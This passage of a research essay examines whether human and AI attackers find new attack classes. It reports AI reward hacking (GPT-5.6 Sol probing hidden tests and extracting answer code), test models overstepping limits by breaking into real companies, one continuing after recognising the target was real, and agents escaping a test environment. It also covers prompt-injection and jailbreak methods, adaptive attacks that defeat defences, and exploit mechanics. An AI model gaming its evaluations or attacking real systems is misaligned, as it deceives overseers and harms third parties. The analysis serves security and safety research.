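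This is OpenAI's own evaluation, and the target, GPT-5.1, was an older model. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. Still, people had lost their lead on at least one test within a year. Small models can also be effective attackers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training raised a small open model's success rate against GPT-4.1 on one standard test from 27.5% to 90%.

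GPT-Red's training also showed a pattern like the displacement seen among human attackers. OpenAI trained it against defending models that were learning at the same time. It began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. As the defenders learned to resist one approach, it moved on to others, and more complex attacks appeared later. They may have come later partly because they take longer to learn, but the repeated dips in GPT-Red's success rate suggest that the defenders' progress mattered too.

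One of the late attacks imitates the target's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and GPT-Red planted text that looked like this reasoning, which the target then continued as if it were its own. Wallace and colleagues believe the method was new when GPT-Red found it, though another team discovered it at about the same time. The technique is new, and arguably a new class of attack if classes are defined narrowly, because a model that has learned to reject other people's instructions may still follow text that looks like its own reasoning.

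GPT-Red used a simpler attack against a real system, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes orders and sets prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by faking the details that mark a message as coming from a trusted administrator.

### Prompt injection as a test of fast adoption

In the most worrying form of prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, email or document for someone's AI agent to read. If the agent can send messages or spend money, it may then do so for the attacker. The agent receives its user's request and the outside text in a single stream, and no mechanism reliably separates them.

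Researchers have discussed prompt injection since 2022. It is a new class of attack because even software that keeps its own commands separate from its data can pass that data to a model that follows instructions in it. It also shares most features of the classes that attackers adopted quickly. It works remotely, it needs no prior access or special skill, and the same text can reach many targets. Vendors cannot remove the weakness with an ordinary patch. If attackers ever adopt new classes quickly, they should have adopted this one.

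People have begun putting prompt injections on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so most people were copying.

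Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the main archive themselves, so most were not attacks in the usual sense. Common aims were to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot, but about 1,500 injections tried to influence what AI systems would say about a person or product. In tests on 13 models, the injections worked at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact.

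The uniformity may come partly from the search method. Khodayari and colleagues found candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an injection that used none of them. The detectors in the zero-day reviews were likewise best at finding known kinds of attack.

Other scans have found clearer signs of crime. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on two, by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Google found instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, and the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though three months is too short to establish a trend. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought that templates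 shared between sites pointed to organised tools. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) adds that most of the injections Google found looked like experiments by individuals, and that the scan did not cover social media.

Reports from the summer suggest that criminals are still interested. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

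Scans like these can confirm that someone planted an injection, but not that an agent followed it, so there is much better evidence of attempts than of losses. Within about three years, people had planted thousands of injections, some of them for fraud, which counts against the claim that attackers ignore new classes of attack. The low success rates and the use of copied templates are more reassuring.

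They may not stay low for long, because the value of a successful injection depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A thief gains nothing from an injection that only spoils a summary. In a survey cited by TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers said they had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. SQL injection took nine years to spread, mainly because each victim required too much work, while prompt injection may have been held back by a lack of victims worth robbing.

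### Tests with known prompts and adaptive attacks

Attackers have mostly used simple wording because it works, but a model that resists their known prompts may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

The experiments by Nasr and colleagues show how large the difference can be. The designers of most of the 12 defences had reported that attackers almost never succeeded, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adjusted their attacks to each defence. The table gives one example of each of the four types they tested.

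| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording that marks which text to trust | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the agent's actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Of the four detectors, PIGuard did best, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the other three. These results assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so they show that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals would pay for them.

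The same thing had happened with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that research on language models may repeat this history.

Adapting an attack doesn't always take much computing power. When the security firm Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to an AI agent called Manus, the agent flagged them to its owner as malicious. The researchers then tried different disguises for the instructions until the agent ran their code before giving any warning. The flaw they used has since been fixed.

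Attackers can also plant false facts, such as a forged sender's name, instead of hidden instructions. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which gets past most existing defences because they look for text that reads like an order. In one demonstration, a fake product review caused a shopping agent to press "Buy Now" while trying to open the rest of the review. The Hacker News calls the attack a new class, which is fair on a narrow definition, although SQL injection also works by passing off an outsider's text as part of a program's own structure. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that it was one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July.

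Developers can use adaptive attackers too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4%. When OpenAI replayed the attacks people wrote for the 2025 contest, GPT-5.6 resisted every one. In harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task OpenAI had kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

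## Optimisers that found exploits nobody had foreseen

The automated attackers that OpenAI and others used against chatbots were language models, which learn from human writing. Older optimisers had no information about people. They began with random designs and kept whichever scored best.

Optimisers are a useful contrast with the human attackers in the security record, who have habits, tools that worked last time and some idea of where flaws usually are. An optimiser that starts from random designs has none of these, and nothing steers it away from cheating unless its designers account for cheating in the score. Experiments with laboratory optimisers therefore can't show what a criminal would choose to do, but they can show how many unlisted failures a search finds when human habits don't guide it.

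### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit for telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The chip was a grid of small cells that software can rewire, and the circuit was to be built from 100 of them. Many people thought such a circuit was impossible, because it would have no clock to time the tones with and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to distinguish.

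1. The program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one way to set up the cells.
2. It loaded each design onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones.
3. It kept the best design and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering designs, favouring those with high scores.
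4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 designs could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100 the best one did it perfectly.

Thompson then held the cells' outputs constant, one at a time, to find out which cells mattered, and only 32 did. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the result, so an engineer working from the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless. Yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held their outputs constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

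*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. Thompson suspected this too, but his paper doesn't report a test on a second chip. He moved the final designs to another part of the same chip, where the best one lost about 7% of its score. Another design scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also made occasional errors when the chip was hotter or colder than during the experiment.

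Thompson had wanted the algorithm to use whatever the silicon could do, so this was not cheating. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes circuits that did get around the task. Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so to get the process started he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise.

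Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were stable enough to pass as oscillation during each two-millisecond measurement. Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

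Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the world they think are relevant. Any safety test run in simulation has the same limit. It can reveal unexpected combinations of the effects its designers included, but not an effect they left out.

### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Many are about scores that didn't measure what the researchers cared about. Karl Sims, for example, scored simulated creatures on their average speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

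GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving it, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, a scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks.

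Other optimisers found mistakes in the software around them. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a ship. He almost immediately got suspiciously good solutions, which applied so much force that the number became too large to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator treated that as a perfectly gentle landing. In a student contest of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, one program learned to play its first move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their maps of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

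### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders scored when none of them was visible to the seekers, and the seekers scored when they could see at least one hider. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them, but they got no reward for doing so.

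After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to get in over ramps, and after about 110 million games the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected progress to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, and an agent holding a box took it along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

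Someone who had watched the first 200 million games would probably have concluded that locking the ramps solved the problem. Unlike the card thieves and password thieves, the seekers had no other known method to fall back on, but they kept searching and found one that the designers didn't know existed.

Packt Hub lists other tricks from the same project. Some hiders got rid of the ramps by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

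### The Go program that lost to a bad player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. The researchers trained their attacker only on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When planning a move, the attacker used KataGo's own neural network to predict the reply, though it couldn't see the network's internal settings.

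The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Even without looking ahead, KataGo plays at about the level of a top European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker had more points under the strict scoring rules for computer Go.

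The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had taken. This attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet this attacker loses to human amateurs, because it has learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

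People can copy the method. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other players have since used the method to beat several other leading programs. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Java deserialisation attacks spread from specialists to others in much the same way.

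From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and by May 2023 the original attacker almost never won. But after more training, which used about half as much computation as before, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the new version with a slightly different form of the same trick. Each improvement in its win rate now took more computation, however, and Wang and colleagues think much more defensive training might make the attack impractical.

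### Reward hacking in language models

Developers train language models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported so much reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR could not get a reliable result.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its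 intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

If METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, but the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It thinks the model's real abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals.

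GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, though METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Unlike Thompson's algorithm, a language model starts with a lot of human knowledge, including how people cheat on tests. The two examples METR gives are things a dishonest programmer might try.

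### How new the exploits were

In the table, an ordinary bug is a mistake in one program or scoring rule that doesn't belong to an established family of attacks.

| Case | What the optimiser exploited | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Physical effects between cells with no wired connection | Arguably a new class |
| Evolved radio | A score that rewarded amplified noise | Ordinary bug, exploited in an unusual way |
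| Sorting program | A test that accepted an empty list | Ordinary bug |
| Aircraft brakes | A number too large to store | New instance of overflow |
| Tic-tac-toe | Opponents that ran out of memory | New instance of denial of service |
| Box surfing | Movement that didn't require contact with the ground | Ordinary bug |
| KataGo, early passing | A poor grasp of when the rules make passing safe | Ordinary bug |
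| KataGo, ring attack | A blind spot for circular groups of stones | New class for Go programs, new instance for machine learning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden tests and answers that it could reach | New instances of information leaks |

Only Thompson's circuit and the ring attack could reasonably be called new classes, and a broad enough definition would exclude both. Engineers already knew that neighbouring components can interfere, and researchers had trained similar attackers against simulated robots before anyone did so against Go programs. So the sceptic is right that even a search without human habits mostly finds familiar kinds of mistake.

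These cases give less support to the sceptic's advice to concentrate on known failures. Feldt could have checked his simulator for overflows, but Baker and colleagues would not have found box surfing on any list of attack classes. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes such results seem more predictable than they were. For example, the people who wrote the sorting test missed that an empty list counts as sorted, though this is obvious once pointed out.

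### Whether the laboratory is a fair guide

A sceptic could dismiss most of these cases as toy problems. Unlike a spammer facing Facebook's filter, the optimisers had a single number to maximise, no penalty for failure and a huge number of attempts. Thompson's algorithm ran about 250,000 tests, and the seekers needed hundreds of millions of games.

This is a good reason not to expect the same rate of discovery against a live system, but a weaker one if the attacker can practise on a copy, as the researchers did with KataGo. The attack they found also worked against programs they had not practised on, although mainly when people played it. The attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

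Flaws also exist in less artificial settings. Layzell's circuits had more to exploit because they were in a real room. Lehman and colleagues also describe an algorithm that found an unknown bug in the arcade game Q*bert and used it to raise the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know about the bug even after decades of play.

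The anecdotes are also heavily selected, like the famous attack classes. People submitted them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which an optimiser worked as intended. We therefore can't use the collection to estimate how often optimisers find unforeseen exploits. OpenAI wrote in its post about hide-and-seek that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways, but this was only an impression.

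KataGo and GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence on this point. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they exploited it both before and after adding their own patch. METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, not to collect examples of cheating, and found enough cheating to ruin the measurement. But neither case gives a rate that applies to AI systems in general.

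The sceptic's best reply is that most of the fixes were simple. Sims let his creatures fall over before he started measuring their speed. Baker and colleagues penalised agents that left the play area. Such fixes often took a few lines of code, and the experiments then worked as intended.

Some repairs failed, though. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists he was working with corrected their model, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, and they gave up on the project.

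Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that was faster than its parent, but the copying rate still rose. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. When Ofria changed the inputs to match normal conditions, the organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates through each family line in the normal environment.

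Easy repairs also depend on someone noticing the problem. Sims could see his creatures falling over, but Ofria's organisms behaved well whenever he tested them. METR has a similar concern about language models. It finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

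## What AI systems have used when they attacked

Language models learn from decades of published attacks, so they might attack in familiar ways. Evidence on this now comes from tests on real software, from criminals and spies who have used AI, and from cases in which models broke into real organisations during what were supposed to be simulations.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model search for unknown flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then searched different files, starting with the most promising,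 and ran the program to test suspected flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug was in the code for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections.

1. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are ranges of bytes that it has sent but the other computer hasn't acknowledged.
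2. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code deletes any gap it fills. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap, the code adds that to the end of the list.
3. If one acknowledgement did both when the list held a single gap, the code would try to attach the new gap to the one it had just deleted, and the machine would crash. This should be impossible, because the acknowledged range would have to start both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far.
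4. But the code doesn't check where the range starts. It compares positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and a start about two billion bytes away makes the subtraction overflow. Both conditions then appear to be true.

An attacker could use this flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. It is subtle, but it combines a missing range check with an integer overflow, the same kind of mistake that NSO exploited in Apple's image decoder.

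The model also found a 17-year-old flaw, close to a textbook buffer overflow, in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The code copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a 96-byte array. A secret value next to the return address would normally catch this, but FreeBSD's compiler setting added one only to functions that store arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this array as numbers. After the initial request, the model found the flaw without human help and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server.

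Carlini and colleagues say that the model's exploitation techniques were well understood, although the flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They take little comfort from this, because most human attackers also reuse known classes of flaw.

### Why so many of the examples are memory flaws

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because the team chose to look for them. They give four reasons for this choice. Critical software such as browsers and operating systems is written in languages that allow memory errors. People have audited this software so often that finding the remaining flaws is a hard test. Automatic tools can confirm that a memory error is real. The team also had a lot of experience with such errors.

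Only the first reason is about where dangerous flaws are. The others are about what makes a good or convenient test, so the examples are weak evidence of what a model would look for on its own.

The automatic check creates another bias because it only detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't. It would miss a new class of failure that involved no such error, so a person would have to recognise that failure from the model's description.

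The model also found logic bugs, including ways to log in without a password and to gain administrator rights without permission, which are old kinds of mistake too. But developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Carlini and colleagues say the exploits they could discuss were the simplest, so the published examples probably make the model's work look more ordinary than it was.

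Some outside evidence suggests that the general improvement is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Linux developers have also noticed a change. One of them, Willy Tarreau, said that security reports about the kernel had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct (InfoQ, 2026).

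### The falling cost of familiar exploits

Mythos Preview improved most at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that these successes were concentrated on two flaws, both since patched. The test also covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so the exploits would not have let a website take over someone's computer.

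Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview recent security patches and asked it to attack the flaws those patches fixed. It built exploits for 8 of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first in just under an hour. Without the source code, it also built exploits for 8 of 21 Windows patches, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had judged that attackers were unlikely or less likely to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

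The Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of a human-made zero-day exploit at about $30,000. The comparison is rough, because a patch shows the model where to look and the $2,000 covers only computing. People with less advanced models can also do this fairly cheaply. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a security researcher describes spending $2,283 and about 20 hours guiding a public Claude model to a working exploit for the outdated version of Chrome inside Discord, a chat program.

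Finding new flaws has become cheap too. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, so the average finding probably cost less than $1,000. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

If attackers choose methods by cost, cheap exploits for familiar kinds of flaws give them less reason to research new classes of attack, at least until defenders fix most of the flaws that AI can find.

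### Longer chains of old flaws

In October 2026 Anthropic described five attacks that an unreleased model had built in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) summarises them, and TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* gives more detail on the Safari and Android flaws. The first row includes a race condition, a mistake that causes trouble only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

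| Target | Main flaws | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Memory corruption, a race condition and a use-after-free | Runs a program on a Mac when the user opens a web page |
| Safari | A use-after-free and a flaw in the browser's sandbox | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is logged in |
| Android | Faulty checks on USB connections and pairing | Copies photos from a locked phone |
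| Windows | A read outside the permitted memory | Crashes a server over the network |
| Linux | A flaw in code that lets one connection use several network paths | Gives full control of a server without a login |

The Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows attacks relied on familiar memory errors, race conditions and missing checks. The model's achievement was combining them. In the Chrome attack, for example, the race condition revealed the memory layout of a more privileged process, which the model needed to exploit the use-after-free.

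Kumari writes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google fixed 62 of the Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, including 13 that could help an attacker escape the sandbox. The Hacker News notes that Apple and Google credit Claude for specific fixes, which readers can check. But Anthropic doesn't say what people did at each step, so readers can't tell how much of each attack the model built by itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that Anthropic places the Windows flaw in the code for QUIC, a network protocol, while the public register of vulnerabilities places it in a different component.

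### Signs of originality

AI systems have sometimes done more than find another instance of an old flaw. In one test described by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for a Chrome flaw from 2023. Known exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped design the test, said nobody had published the technique the model used. He had privately discussed the same plan with the writer of an earlier exploit, but they quickly dismissed it as too complex.

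The technique was therefore new to the public, but experts had already thought of it and decided against trying it. A model that can do tedious work at length may use many such ideas. Carlini and colleagues expect this to weaken defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious. An attacker with such a model could get past those defences without discovering a new class of flaw.

Anthropic has also used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography. A summary that accompanies the study by Xiao and colleagues mentions an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also mentions a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The reduced version scrambles the data fewer times than the full cipher does. A new attack on one cipher isn't necessarily a new class of attack, but finding one is closer to original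 research than finding a buffer overflow. GPT-Red's fake reasoning is another sign that models can find new methods.

### Criminals and spies who used AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with the help of AI, the first such case it had seen. They planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google alerted the vendor, possibly before anyone used it. Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

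The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers. The programmer had written an exception that wrongly trusted some logins. Automatic tools that look for crashes would miss this flaw because the program runs normally. Google thinks language models are good at finding such flaws because they can compare what a programmer seems to have intended with what the code does. But logic errors like this are an old class of flaw, and the attacker still needed a valid password.

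Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of their methods are familiar, even though Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, which should be more original than average.

A Russian espionage group got into accounts mainly through a form of phishing that abuses the real sign-in process of cloud email services. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, began most of their intrusions with stolen credentials. One of these criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. People have searched for such mistakes for years, but few could have searched so many apps.

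AI also changed how attackers organised their work. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign, which it suspected was state-sponsored, in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had seen the same approach in every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The Russian group, for example, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

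Some attackers looked for unknown flaws. A Chinese-speaking espionage group had AI agents reverse-engineer security products and network appliances. The agents guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products. One such effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. But the agents compared their guesses with a collection of earlier findings and exploits, which would steer them towards familiar classes of flaw. Google describes attackers doing something similar with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities.

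In another new instance of an old class of attack, a French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented race condition in how WordPress reinstalls itself. The exploit created an administrator account on at least four websites without a valid password.

The best example of a new class of attack in these cases is prompt injection, where AI was the target as well as the tool. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the company's keys for several AI services to him. He used the stolen keys to continue his attacks, and a later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods. Scans of the web had found little proof that such attacks worked, so this confirmed theft is important evidence that criminals can profit from them.

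### Three break-ins during tests

In all these cases, people chose the targets and often the methods. The closest evidence of what AI systems choose on their own comes from tests that went wrong.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, using any method. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

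In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another case, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's application by reading credentials from a debugging page left open to the public and using SQL injection, which rain.forest.puppy had described in 1998.

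Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's new programmers to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account with the public package repository, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find a free number or the money to buy one, it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, one of which belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package stole the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems.

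The persistence is striking, but the method closely resembles dependency confusion, which Birsan had published five years earlier. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, rather than complex vulnerabilities. These techniques still did real damage, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing its report had detected the break-in.

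That same month, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment.

### Easy routes first

Anthropic's models already had an open path to the internet and found poorly protected systems there. OpenAI's agents had no such path and used a previously unknown flaw. Human attackers, such as those behind Operation Triangulation, behave much the same way. The OpenAI case is evidence that AI systems will look for new instances of known classes of attack when they need them, but not that they will look for new classes.

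ExploitGym, a laboratory test that Cheng and colleagues describe, gives some further support. In each task, a model has to use a particular known flaw to take over a program and retrieve a secret. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it took over the program in some other way. Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of its 36 successes. The other way was presumably easier in many of these cases, though the totals don't show this.

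The pattern is based on very few incidents, and the companies' models and test environments differed. Anthropic's account is self-reported, although the company was discussing an independent review with METR when it published. The models had been told to carry out a break-in, and such exercises usually reward players for recognising known weaknesses. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

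For most of the runs, the models' written reasoning also treated the real systems as part of the exercise, so they had no reason to avoid attention or worry about getting caught. Their reactions differed when the signs that the systems were real became clearer. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

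Training on human attacks could explain why AI systems used familiar methods just as well as the cost model does. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give a capable model a realistic system with every known route of attack closed and see whether it found a new class of attack or gave up. This test would be hard to set up because researchers would have to be sure that no familiar flaws remained, and Mythos Preview found such flaws in software that experts had been checking for decades.

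## Whether breach frequencies can settle a question about catastrophe

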